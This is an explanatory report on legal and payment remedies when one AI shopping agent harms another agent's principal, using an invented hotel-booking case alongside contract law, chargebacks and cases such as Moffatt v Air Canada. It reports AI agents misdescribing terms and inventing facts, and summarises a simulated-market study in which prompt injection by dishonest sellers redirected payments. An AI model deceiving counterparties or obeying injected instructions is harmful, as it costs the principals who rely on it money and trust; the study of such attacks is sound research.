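# Dispute Resolution and Remedies When One AI Agent Harms Another's Principal

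## What happens when one AI agent harms another agent's principal?

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions for a person or organization, called its principal. These actions can include comparing offers, bargaining, filling in the checkout form and paying. When a shopper's agent buys from a shop's agent, the money may move before any human on either side has read the terms. If the purchase goes wrong, the principal who loses out never spoke to anybody and has to work out whom to complain to, whether the deal can be undone, and who, if anyone, owes money for the loss.

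Agents still do very little of the world's buying. From Black Friday to Cyber Monday in 2026 the payment processor Stripe recorded $20 million in agent orders, as Landymore reported in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (2026). Stripe had handled $40 billion in payments of all kinds over the same stretch a year earlier, so the agents' part comes to roughly 0.05%. Adyen, another payment company, put its own figure below 0.5%, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption*. (Retail counts like these leave out the payments that programs make to one another in stablecoins, for instance over the x402 protocol.)

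But agent spending is growing fast. Through Stripe, it reached 115 times its September 1 level, a yearly rate above $1 billion, and flights, travel and lodging made up over 40% of it in early to mid-November, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). Agent orders averaged $218 over the holiday season, against $98 for direct purchases, and agents' travel orders averaged $509 over the preceding three months, according to *Agentic BFCM* (2026) from the fraud-prevention firm Forter. In the week of November 23, 80% of the agent orders Forter tracked went through a store's ordinary web pages, so most of these purchases probably had an agent on only one side. Dealings between two agents are rarer still, and much of the evidence on them comes from experiments.

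### Ana's hotel room

The following sections use one invented case. Ana tells her agent to book a refundable room for at most $900. The hotel's agent offers one at $840 and calls the rate flexible, though it is non-refundable. Ana's agent accepts and pays. When the trip is cancelled, the hotel keeps the money.

Ana and the hotel are the two principals, and each is the other's counterparty. Each has an agent, and each agent has an agent provider, the company that builds or runs it (possibly the same company for both). A payment firm moved the $840. A platform such as a booking site may have brought the two agents together and ranked the offers. In *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, Wagman (2026) considers much the same list of parties when asking who might bear the loss in a case like this, and argues that no rule today decides among them. In *AI shopping agents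 are coming. No one is ready for them*, Kahn (2026) reports that Courtney Robinson of the finance platform Akoya described liability at an industry panel in June as "being negotiated company to company".

Ana's instructions and limits are her agent's mandate. The mandate set a price cap and required a right to a refund. The agent's booking was within the cap but did not include the right to a refund. This is a misauthorized transaction, in which a genuine agent with valid credentials makes a purchase its principal did not want. Nobody stole Ana's card or impersonated her agent, so a payment firm that checks only credentials and spending limits will find nothing wrong with the purchase.

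At the least, Ana could complain to someone with the power to act, who would hear her account and give her an answer. She might get a reversal, in which the hotel returns her $840 and gets its room back to sell. Or she might get compensation, a payment for her loss whether or not the booking stands. For example, her agent provider could pay her $840 while the hotel keeps its sale. The sum is the same, but a claim against the hotel would require her to show that its agent misdescribed the rate, while a claim against her provider would require her to show that her own agent ignored a condition she had set.

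Reversal and compensation can also differ in amount. Suppose the trip goes ahead, the hotel has no room for her, and she pays $1,100 for another room at the last minute. Reversal returns $840. The extra $260, if anybody owes it, would have to come as compensation, which a channel that can only return payments can't provide.

### What can go wrong

Non-delivery is the oldest harm and the easiest to spot. Ana pays, then finds that there is no room, or no hotel. People fall for fake shops too, but an agent can pay one very quickly. Ami Badani, the marketing chief of the chip designer Arm, cited an article that counted 4,000 new shopping sites in the first eight days of November 2026, one in five of them run by scammers. Lichtenberg reports this figure second-hand, with no source beyond Badani's remark.

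Ana's case is at least partly one of deception by the other side's agent. The room exists and the hotel will hold it for her, but the description was false.

An agent can also misread or exceed its mandate on its own. Wagman imagines a family that gives its agent $5,000 to plan a vacation. The agent books non-refundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. It also accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags without saying so. Every merchant delivers exactly what the agent ordered. Ana's case is partly this kind of error, because her agent accepted the word "flexible" without checking the cancellation terms. The overlap will complicate her dispute, since the hotel can blame her agent and her agent's provider can blame the hotel's agent.

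A principal may also just get a worse deal. Ana's agent books a refundable room for $840 when a more capable agent would have got it for $790. She pays $50 more, even though nobody lied and her agent kept to its mandate.

Finally, a dealing can hurt someone who had no part in it. If the hotel's agent wins Ana's booking by telling her agent that the inn next door has bedbugs, and it hasn't, the inn has lost a sale in a conversation it will never see. (Agents can also do damage with no transaction anywhere in sight, which is a separate problem with its own section.)

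### A simulated market

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at Microsoft, built an artificial market in *Magentic Marketplace* where several of these harms occur. In the larger version, 100 agents shop for invented customers and 300 agents sell for invented businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wants one to three items plus one or two extras, such as outdoor seating or live music. The shopping agent doesn't know at first who offers what at which price, so it must search and ask. Selling agents answer and make structured offers, and the shopping agent pays for the one it picks. The market had no action for undoing a sale, though the researchers mention refunds as a possible addition.

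They scored each purchase with a simple formula:

U = V × F − P

V is how much meeting the need is worth to the customer (set at twice the average price of the items), P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any. A meal worth $40 to the customer and priced at $18 scores 22 if it has everything the customer asked for. If it lacks the outdoor seating they requested, it scores −18, as if they had received nothing for their money. This is harsh for a lunch but about right for Ana, whose refund term turned out to be the only one that mattered.

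The agents did fairly well when sellers were honest. Even with plain keyword search, the commercial models got better results for their customers than choosing at random among the businesses with the right items, or choosing the cheapest of them. Lengthening the list of search results from three to a hundred cut the customers' total score by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

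Agents took the first offer to arrive between 60% and 100% of the time and rarely took the third. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times. The preference was weakest when GPT-4.1 chose contractors, where the first offer won 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. A customer whose agent does this may well overpay, but it's hard to say who wronged them, because the seller only replied quickly.

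The researchers also planted dishonest sellers. Some claimed awards they hadn't won or made up reviews. Others spread scare stories about competitors, including one about a disease outbreak at a named rival, which makes that rival the injured outsider. Still others used prompt injection, text that poses as a system instruction so that the agent reading it will obey. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was barely affected, but prompt injection often got GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the dishonest seller. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier and have since been replaced by better ones, so the percentages don't predict how newer models will behave. The differences between models in the same market seem more likely to last, because some people will always use cheaper agents.

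### Project Deal

Normally nobody can tell how much a cheaper agent costs its principal, because nobody sees the deal that a better agent would have struck. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, set up a classified-ads market in which it could measure this cost. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports on the market, which ran for a week in December 2025 among 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco.

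Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they would sell, what they might buy and at what prices. Each employee then got an agent with $100 to spend, and the agents haggled in ordinary language on Slack, the company's chat program, and made deals without human approval. In the market whose deals were carried out, the agents struck 186 deals across more than 500 listed items, for a total of a little over $4,000, and the employees later met to swap the goods. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned, which the short interview had evidently not covered. Another agent, arranging a day out with a colleague's dog, invented a recent house move for the person it represented. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human chatting online. The invention did no harm, but the word "flexible" could have reached Ana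 in the same way, without anyone at the hotel wanting to mislead her.

The market that counted was one of four that Anthropic ran in parallel with the same people and goods. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, instead, and nobody knew who had which model.

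Opus users closed about two more deals each than Haiku users. Items sold through Opus in one mixed market and through Haiku in the other brought $3.64 more on average when Opus sold them. Across all four markets, Opus sellers got an estimated $2.68 more for the same item and Opus buyers paid an estimated $2.45 less, at a mean price of about $20 and a median of $12. The same buyer paid $38 for a broken folding bike when Haiku sold it and $65 when Opus did. The samples are small (44 items in the paired comparison), but the price gaps are statistically significant. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no significant effect, so a principal probably can't close the gap just by giving tougher instructions.

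The people with the weaker agent mostly don't seem to have noticed the disadvantage. Participants rated deals on a seven-point scale on which 4 is fair to both sides, and the averages were 4.05 for Opus deals and 4.06 for Haiku deals. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their outcomes, 17 put the Opus result higher and 11 the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce. This doesn't show that nobody can tell, because the sample is small, everyone in it volunteered and worked for Anthropic, and a ranking of bundles reflects how much someone likes the goods as well as the price. Still, these people saw the outcomes of all four markets before they answered, while an ordinary shopper sees only one.

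### Harm that nobody reports

Most remedies for a bad purchase start when the injured person complains. That works well for non-delivery but badly for many other problems.

Ana found out that her rate wasn't flexible only because her trip fell through. Suppose the hotel's agent sells 1,000 rooms as "flexible" and 50 of the guests cancel. If half of those complain and 80% of the complaints succeed, the hotel gives 20 refunds. A tribunal that never made a mistake would raise the number to 25, but it would do nothing for the other 950 guests, who also paid for a right to cancel that they didn't have. Each of them lost less than Ana did, but the hotel has little reason to correct its agent when it has to refund only 20 bookings in 1,000. These numbers are made up, but in any such case the share of people who notice the harm limits how many can get a remedy, and no improvement in the later steps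 can make up for a share near zero.

A worse bargain is harder to remedy because it may not be a wrong at all. Someone who haggles badly at a flea market has no claim on the seller. Any grievance would be against the agent provider, and proving it would take comparisons that no single customer can make. Anthropic needed four copies of a market and a random draw to detect a gap of two or three dollars. A provider, platform or payment firm that handles thousands of similar deals could look for such patterns, though some may have reasons not to. Wagman warns that once a provider earns money from merchants, it has a conflict of interest that the user can't see. Landymore reports that Meta hopes to cover the cost of its free Muse agent with transaction fees on the purchases the agent makes. Muse placed 53% of the agent orders on Forter's network in the last week of November. Such fees don't prove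 that anyone is steering purchases, but a shopper would struggle to find out if someone were.

A person who approves each purchase can catch some of this, and some products still require this approval. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) promises a security check before every payment. It is hard to say how much agent buying works this way, because Forter counts any order an agent placed as an agent's order, whether or not a person approved it first. Few shoppers seem eager to drop the step. Lichtenberg notes that 9% of the 25,590 consumers in a January survey by the consultancy Accenture were open to fully autonomous shopping.

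Approval would have done little to protect Ana, however. She would have seen a hotel, a total of $840 and the word "flexible", and would quite likely have said yes. The approval step is also unlikely to last. OpenAI expects its users to delegate more over time (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*), and Wagman thinks agents should not need approval for every purchase, since an agent that does is only "a faster checkout button". If Ana approved an instruction and left the purchases to her agent, the instruction would be all she herself had agreed to. Contract law would determine whether the hotel could hold her to more than that.

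## Whom does the law hold to a bargain struck between two machines?

Ana is probably bound by the booking unless she finds a ground for undoing it. Courts treat software as a tool, so someone who uses it to make contracts is a party to those contracts. Ana's agent has no obligations under them and can't sue or be sued, because it isn't a legal person, meaning a human being or an entity, such as a company, with its own rights and duties. It also has no money to pay a judgment. Any claim over the room therefore has to be brought by and against people or companies.

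Lawyers normally use "agent" to mean a person or company that acts for a principal. The American Law Institute, a body of judges and scholars, excluded computer programs from that definition in its *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) because a program isn't a person. It classed them as instruments of the people who use them.

The difference matters most when an agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose Ana had sent a human assistant to book the room. The booking would bind her if the hotel reasonably believed that the assistant had authority to make it, even if the assistant had broken a limit that only the two of them knew about. If the assistant had told the clerk that Ana would take only a refundable room, the hotel would have known the limit and couldn't hold her to a nonrefundable booking. The assistant might also owe Ana compensation for disobeying her. Software can't owe compensation,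 but a court could still apply the rule about known limits by analogy. The outcome may therefore depend heavily on whether Ana's agent mentioned the refund condition to the hotel's agent.

*Amazon v Perplexity* seems to be the closest that US appeals courts have come in 2026 to ruling on agent purchases. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose assistant can shop on Amazon's site for a user. Amazon sued under an anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and won an order that kept the assistant out while the case went on. On August 4 the Ninth Circuit lifted the order because the user, not Perplexity, "accessed" Amazon's computers, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) reports that the court called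 the assistant "a tool, not a person".

That fits the usual view of software, but it settles little for Ana, because the judges were deciding who may enter a website, not who pays for a bad purchase. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) stresses that they decided on the facts before them, and they sent the case back to the lower court. They reasoned in part that the assistant "cannot operate wholly independently" of its user and Perplexity's servers (quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction*, 2026). An agent that spends a monthly budget without further orders might be a harder case. No court seems to have decided yet whether a shopper can get out of a purchase that an AI agent got wrong.

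### The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act

Every US state except New York has adopted the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The federal E-SIGN Act, which partly overlaps with it, applies in every state. Section 9 of the uniform act attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and the drafters' comments treat the acts of a person's own program as that person's acts. Under section 14, two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no human knew what they were doing or looked at the terms (the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14* gives that state's version).

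For this purpose, an electronic agent is a program that starts or responds to a transaction without a human reviewing what it does. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* finds this definition broad enough that today's shopping agents could qualify. The definition's drafters also foresaw programs that learn from experience, and left courts to interpret the definition accordingly.

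Ana therefore can't escape the deal by pointing out that no human agreed to it. But section 14 doesn't determine the deal's terms. Ohio's version, in Trellis' *Automated transaction*, leaves them to the rest of contract law. Ana can therefore argue for a refund without undoing the deal. The hotel's agent offered a "flexible" rate, her agent accepted it, and a traveler would normally take "flexible" to mean that she can cancel. If that is the contract, the hotel owes her the refund. The hotel will answer that the offer linked to cancellation terms, and courts usually give a specific clause more weight than a loose word. Her chances would depend on how prominent those terms were and whether the hotel's agent had made them part of its offer at all.

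Under Section 10, an individual can avoid the effect of an error made in dealing with someone else's electronic agent if the agent gave no opportunity to prevent or correct it. The individual must promptly notify the other side on learning of the error, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from what was received. The usual example is a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a site with no confirmation page. The parties can't contract out of this right, so a line in the hotel's terms making guests responsible for all errors wouldn't remove it.

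The Future of Privacy Forum reads the act broadly, as letting people avoid purchases by their agents when they had no chance to correct a mistake. The act's wording is narrower, because it covers an error "made by the individual". Ana made no error herself, since she asked for a refundable room and her agent misread the offer.

Ana's best reply is that if her agent's acceptance counts as her act, its misreading should count as her error. This argument has some merit, but the text is against her. Section 14 has one rule for two electronic agents and another for an electronic agent dealing with an individual, and section 10 uses the language of an individual dealing with a machine. The purpose also weighs against her. A person facing a checkout page has nobody to tell that she meant 10, whereas an agent can reread an offer before accepting it. Even if a court accepted Ana's argument, the hotel's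 agent could defeat the claim by sending a final summary marked "non-refundable" and asking for confirmation. Her agent might confirm it in a fraction of a second, without Ana seeing it.

The section might be more useful if the shopping agent legally belongs to someone else. Some checkout features work inside a chatbot that a company runs on terms agreed with merchants. If a court treated that chatbot as the company's electronic agent, and Ana typed the wrong date into it, she would be an individual who made an error in dealing with another person's program. The section would still cover only her own errors. For anything outside these rules, section 10 refers the parties to their contract and to other law, including the law of mistake.

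### Quoine v B2C2

The best-known case on a mistake between two programs is the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and, by its own estimate, did around 98% of the market-making on it, keeping buy and sell orders posted so that others could trade. Its program set those orders by copying prices from other exchanges. On April 13, 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update the program, so it could no longer receive outside prices and stopped posting new orders for trades between ether and bitcoin. A warning that should have alerted the staff was switched off.

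The old orders ran out over six days. Late on April 19, the exchange's software calculated from the few remaining prices that two customers could no longer cover their loans of ether, and it began automatically buying ether for them at the best price on offer. That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose own program normally worked from the 20 best orders on the exchange. With too few orders left, the program used a fallback price of 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04. A director, Maxime Boonen, had set the fallback so that the program would always have a price to use.

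The programs made 13 trades at roughly 250 times the market rate. B2C2 received 3,092.5 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which would normally have fetched around 12 bitcoin. The exchange didn't check whether the customers had the money to cover their trades. One of them had just sold some 3,000 bitcoin with about 13.5 in its account. The next day Quoine cancelled the trades and reversed the entries.

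B2C2 sued for breach of contract and won. Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine pointed to a risk statement on its website that allowed it to cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the judges found that this statement had never become part of the contract.

The remaining argument was mistake. Singapore law lets a party escape a contract if that party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew it. Under equity, a body of law based on fairness, a court can also intervene if the other side merely should have known and behaved unconscionably. Four of the five judges found no mistake about a term. The programs had bought at the best available price, as designed. The customers had wrongly assumed that the exchange would work properly.

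The majority then asked what B2C2 knew, which is the part of its reasoning that matters for AI agents. Nobody at the firm was aware of the trades at the time, so the judges looked to the programmer, Boonen. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept the fallback price, and whether he set out to profit from that. They also considered anything that he or whoever ran the program learned between its writing and the trades. On the evidence, Boonen wanted to keep the program running and protect the firm, and thought it unlikely that anyone would trade at that price.

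Critics of the trial decision had objected that a programmer can hardly know of a mistake that somebody else will make months later, so firms that trade by algorithm might escape the doctrine. The majority answered that it is enough for the programmer to foresee the type of mistake and design the program to exploit it. It also reasoned that the customers' side had chosen a way of trading that has no final check of the terms, and that a court shouldn't add one afterwards.

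Jonathan Mance dissented. He would have asked what a human being would have thought on seeing the trades, and he considered it obvious that they would have known something had gone wrong. B2C2 itself had emailed Quoine at 6:15 the next morning about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority read the email as a sign of innocence, because someone who had planned for the breakdown would be unlikely to have reported it.

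B2C2 did not get its bitcoin back, however. The trial judge had refused to order Quoine to return the coins because their price had risen so much since the trades, and left damages for a later hearing. The appeal judges rejected a separate claim that Quoine held the coins in trust. This left B2C2 entitled to compensation, because Quoine had no right to reverse the trades.

Mance's approach seems better suited to AI agents, because the majority built its test on programs that always give the same output for the same input. Boonen chose the number 10, whereas a language model produced the word "flexible", probably without anyone choosing it. One company trained the model and another gave it instructions, and it might describe the same rate differently tomorrow. There may be no programmer who foresaw Ana's mistake. But the majority's rule about later knowledge could still help some guests. Once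 the hotel's staff have learned from complaints that its agent calls non-refundable rooms flexible, a decision to leave it running begins to look like taking advantage. A guest who books after that might win even if the first guest to complain lost.

American law is more favorable to Ana. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981) lets a mistaken party avoid a contract if the mistake concerned a basic assumption, made the exchange materially worse for her, and the other side had reason to know of it or caused it through its own fault. Ana could argue that the hotel's agent caused her mistake. The hotel would reply that the rule doesn't protect a party who has taken on the risk of a mistake, and that anyone who sends software to shop takes the risk that it misreads something. It is quite uncertain how courts will divide that risk.

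### Trades that stock exchanges cancel

Quoine lost largely because it had no rule of its own that allowed it to cancel the trades. US stock exchanges have a rule that lets them cancel a trade as "clearly erroneous" if its price or some other term is obviously wrong, and everyone who trades there has accepted this in advance.

Exchanges used their power to cancel trades on a large scale after the crash of May 6, 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour. As ordinary orders disappeared, some automatic sell orders traded at a cent a share and some buy orders at $100,000. Many of these prices were placeholders that market makers had posted because they had to quote a price, much like B2C2's fallback. The exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities, all made between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m. at prices at least 60% away from the last price before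 2:40.

The exchanges already had the power to cancel trades, but they chose the 60% line after the crash. Someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, while someone who sold the same share for $17 did not, and neither could have known where the line would fall. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator, criticized the process as opaque. In September 2010 it approved fixed thresholds. The threshold was 30% for events affecting more than 20 stocks and 10% for those affecting five to 20. For smaller events it was 10% for shares up to $25, 5% for shares up to $50 and 3% above that. Price bands introduced in 2013 now prevent most such trades.

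Cancelling a trade can hurt people who did nothing wrong. A firm that bought shares at a cent and resold them minutes later at $30 could have its purchase cancelled and still have to deliver the shares it sold. That is another reason to set the threshold for cancellation in advance and to decide quickly. Exchanges can do both because each sees both sides of a trade and the prices just before it. In 2010 they also had three days before shares and money changed hands, so they could often cancel a trade without having to recover a payment.

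A price threshold would have caught the trades on Quoine's exchange immediately, but it would not help Ana, since $840 is an ordinary price for her room. A booking site could, for instance, adopt a rule that when an agent's sales message conflicts with the recorded cancellation terms, the wording more favorable to the guest prevails. That would resolve Ana's case without investigating what anybody knew. The site would have to keep the messages, though, and hotels would have to accept the rule before listing their rooms.

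### What the hotel's agent said

Ana probably has a better claim in misrepresentation, the law on false statements that lead someone into a contract. Such a claim has a precedent of sorts. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days, but it linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and flew, and the airline refused the reduction.

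In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims online. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what its agents or representatives said, including its chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

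Moffatt had to show that the airline owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue and careless, and that he reasonably relied on it and lost money. Air Canada argued that he could have followed the link. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should check one part of a website against another. He awarded Moffatt C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 for the difference in fares plus interest and fees. The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, and this one dealt with a chatbot talking to a human, but the reasoning uses ordinary law and would apply equally to a hotel.

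Reliance is the step most open to dispute in Ana's case, because it was her agent that relied on the hotel's statement. A person on a phone may reasonably skip the small print, but an agent can read all of it in about a second, so a court might expect it to. That would be rather harsh, as it would leave shoppers who use software less protected against false statements than shoppers who don't. A court might prefer to ask what the hotel could expect, and a hotel that shows the word "flexible" to shopping agents presumably expects them to act on it.

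In the United States, Ana may be able to undo the booking without proving carelessness. A contract is generally voidable, meaning that the misled party can choose to undo it, if a false statement was material, or important to the deal, and she was justified in relying on it, even if the other side made it honestly. Ana could base her case on what the hotel's agent told hers and would not need to find a guilty programmer, which Quoine failed to do. To get compensation as well, she would normally need to show carelessness or fraud.

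### Newer rules

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template that has no force in a country until the legislature enacts it. It attributes an automated system's action to a person by whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have agreed on none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to take that action.

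Under the model law, the other side also can't rely on a system's action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. This rule is closer to Mance's dissent than to the majority in *Quoine*, because it doesn't depend on what a programmer had in mind. It would help Ana if her agent had told the hotel's agent that she needed a refundable room. If her agent hadn't, the hotel would have had no reason to think that the booking would surprise her. An agent that states its principal's limits may protect her better, at least for limits like a right to a refund, but disclosing a $900 price cap would also show the seller how much it could charge.

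California's AB 316 has been in force since January 1, 2026. A defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer argue in a California court that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That rules out the argument attributed to Air Canada. The statute creates no new right to sue, and defendants can still dispute causation, argue that they couldn't have foreseen the harm, or blame someone else. In Ana's case the hotel and her agent provider could go on blaming each other, which was the more likely obstacle anyway. (The other claims that she or a stranger to the deal might bring, in negligence or product liability, belong to a later section.)

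The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* is a proposed regulation dated November 11, 2026. The European Parliament and the Council still have to agree on a text, and the rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force. Article 26 covers businesses that offer consumers software able to conclude contracts for them. On first use, as lawyers at William Fry explain in Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), the consumer would choose to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria she sets (above a certain price, say), or none, and she could change her choice at any time. Before she confirms a contract, the agent would have to show her the key information. She would keep her ordinary consumer rights even if she chose to confirm none. The article doesn't cover financial services.

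Suppose Ana had told her agent to ask for her approval only on non-refundable bookings. The agent treated this one as refundable, so it wouldn't have asked her. Such a filter depends on the judgment of the agent whose mistakes it is supposed to catch. A price limit is more reliable, because software rarely misreads a number, but Ana's booking was within her limit.

Article 26 would probably do more about conflicts of interest. If the agent's provider receives a payment for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest with the merchant, the agent would have to disclose this and get the consumer's confirmation, whatever setting she chose. An agent funded by subscriptions could therefore buy on its own, while one funded by commissions would have to ask each time. This requirement might well apply to the transaction fees that Meta hopes will pay for Muse.

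According to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), any breach of these duties would itself be an unfair commercial practice, and the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover in some cross-border cases. On the day the proposal was published, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, left open whether it would protect people well in dealings involving AI agents. Fines may make agent providers more careful, but customers don't receive the money. Ana would still have to bring her own claim to get her $840 back, and a lawyer could easily cost more than the room. If she paid by card, she would probably try her card issuer first.

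## How do card chargebacks work, and do they cover an agent's mistakes?

Ana has a fair chance of getting her $840 back through her card issuer if she can show the hotel's agent misdescribed the rate. If only her own agent was at fault, a chargeback probably won't help. Chargebacks cover payments the cardholder didn't authorize and purchases where the seller didn't deliver what it promised, and an agent can make a bad purchase without either happening.

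### Where the $840 goes

Ana's payment to the hotel involves two banks. Her bank, the issuer, gave her the card, and the hotel's bank, the acquirer, collects card payments for the hotel. A network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two banks and sets rules that both have agreed to follow.

When Ana's agent paid by credit card, the issuer sent the money through the network to the acquirer, which passed it on to the hotel. Ana is not out of pocket until she pays her bill. Once she tells the issuer what went wrong, she can withhold the $840 while the issuer investigates, and many issuers also give a temporary credit. At this point the hotel still has the money, and Ana has not yet repaid the issuer.

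The issuer then files the dispute under a reason code, which identifies the type of complaint and determines what evidence counts. Visa uses 10.4 for fraud in online purchases and 13.3 for goods or services that aren't as described. Mastercard's nearest codes are 4837 and 4853, according to *AI Agent Chargeback Liability* (2026), a guide from Chargeflow, a firm that contests chargebacks for merchants. The network takes $840 from the acquirer and gives it to the issuer, and the acquirer recovers it from the hotel, usually with a fee. If the hotel can't pay, the acquirer bears the loss. That makes chargebacks a fairly good remedy against fake shops, because the money can still be taken from the acquirer after the shop has vanished.

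The hotel can accept the loss or contest it by sending its booking record, cancellation terms and messages. Contesting a dispute over goods or services usually moves the $840 back to the hotel's side. The issuer can then drop the case and bill Ana, or pursue it in a further round, pre-arbitration, in which each bank gets a last chance to concede. If neither does, the card network decides the case from the documents. The losing bank pays the $840 plus fees that can reach hundreds of dollars, so few disputes over one hotel room are worth taking to the network.

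The networks usually give cardholders about 120 days to complain and give the banks roughly 20 to 45 days for each reply, so a case that both banks fight to the end can last several months. The network's ruling determines only which bank bears the loss, so Ana and the hotel could still sue each other afterwards.

### Credit cards and debit cards

US law gives Ana rights against her issuer that don't depend on the networks. Her rights for credit cards come from the Fair Credit Billing Act of 1974, implemented by Regulation Z, and those for debit cards and electronic transfers come from the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, publishes both regulations with official comments. The CFPB's *§ 1026.13 Billing error resolution* contains the main procedure for credit cards, and Benton's *Error Resolution Procedures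 Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E* (2025) explains the one for debit cards.

| | Credit card (Regulation Z) | Debit card or transfer (Regulation E) |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's deadline | Written notice within 60 days of the first statement showing the charge | Spoken or written notice within 60 days of that statement |
| Bank's deadline | Acknowledgment in 30 days, decision within two full billing cycles and at most 90 days | 10 business days, or 45 days with a provisional credit (90 for point-of-sale debit purchases) |
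| Money in the meantime | Customer can withhold the disputed amount; provisional credit is optional | Money has already left the account; bank must credit it provisionally if it needs more than 10 business days |
| Seller didn't deliver as agreed | A ground for dispute | Not on the list of errors |

The last row matters most to Ana because, if she paid by debit card, the law gives her no right to dispute the charge on the ground that the hotel broke its promise. She would depend on the card network's rules, which also cover debit cards, and on whether her bank is willing to use them.

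Even with a credit card, she could run out of time. Suppose she books in January for a trip in June, and the trip falls through in May. The 60 days started with the statement that first showed the charge, so they ended around April, before she had any reason to ask for a refund. The card networks' time limit for complaints about services usually starts later, from the date of the service or the cancellation, so she may still have time to file one.

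The bank generally can't take back a credit for an error once its legal deadline has passed, even if it later learns that the customer was wrong. *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z* (Sonbuchner, 2021) describes the same finality for debit cards. An issuer that credits Ana and then loses to the hotel in arbitration may therefore have to absorb the $840.

Regulation Z also lets a cardholder raise against the card issuer any claim or defense she has against the seller, except tort claims, if the seller won't settle the dispute (CFPB, *§ 1026.12 Special credit card provisions*). Ana could use this right to argue that the hotel's false statement lets her undo the contract. A claim for compensation for a careless statement, like Moffatt's against Air Canada, would be excluded because it is a tort claim.

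To use this right, Ana must first try to settle with the hotel, and she can withhold only what she still owes on the purchase. The purchase must have cost more than $50 and taken place in her home state or within 100 miles of her address. Most people book hotels farther away than that, but state law determines where an online purchase took place, so Ana may be able to argue that hers qualifies. The right does not apply to debit cards.

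### Why "unauthorized" is a poor fit

Cardholders have the strongest protection against unauthorized use. Regulation Z limits a credit cardholder's liability to $50, and generally to nothing when someone without authority uses only the card's details online. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* notes that a debit cardholder's liability is typically limited to up to $500 if the customer reports the problem in time. Many issuers waive the customer's liability for both kinds of card.

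Under Regulation Z, use is unauthorized if a person other than the cardholder makes it without actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit. Ana would have trouble showing this however a court classifies her agent. If the agent is a tool, as the Ninth Circuit described Perplexity's, then Ana made the purchase herself. If the agent or its provider counts as another person, then Ana gave that person her card. Under the CFPB's comments, a cardholder who lends her card to someone, such as a relative or coworker, owes the money if that person spends too much, unless she had already told the issuer that the person no longer had permission.

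Regulation E leads to the same result. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1005.2 Definitions*, a consumer who gives someone access to her account is "fully liable" for transfers that exceed the authority she gave, until she notifies the bank. The bank must prove that a disputed transfer was authorized, but showing that Ana connected her agent to the account may well be enough.

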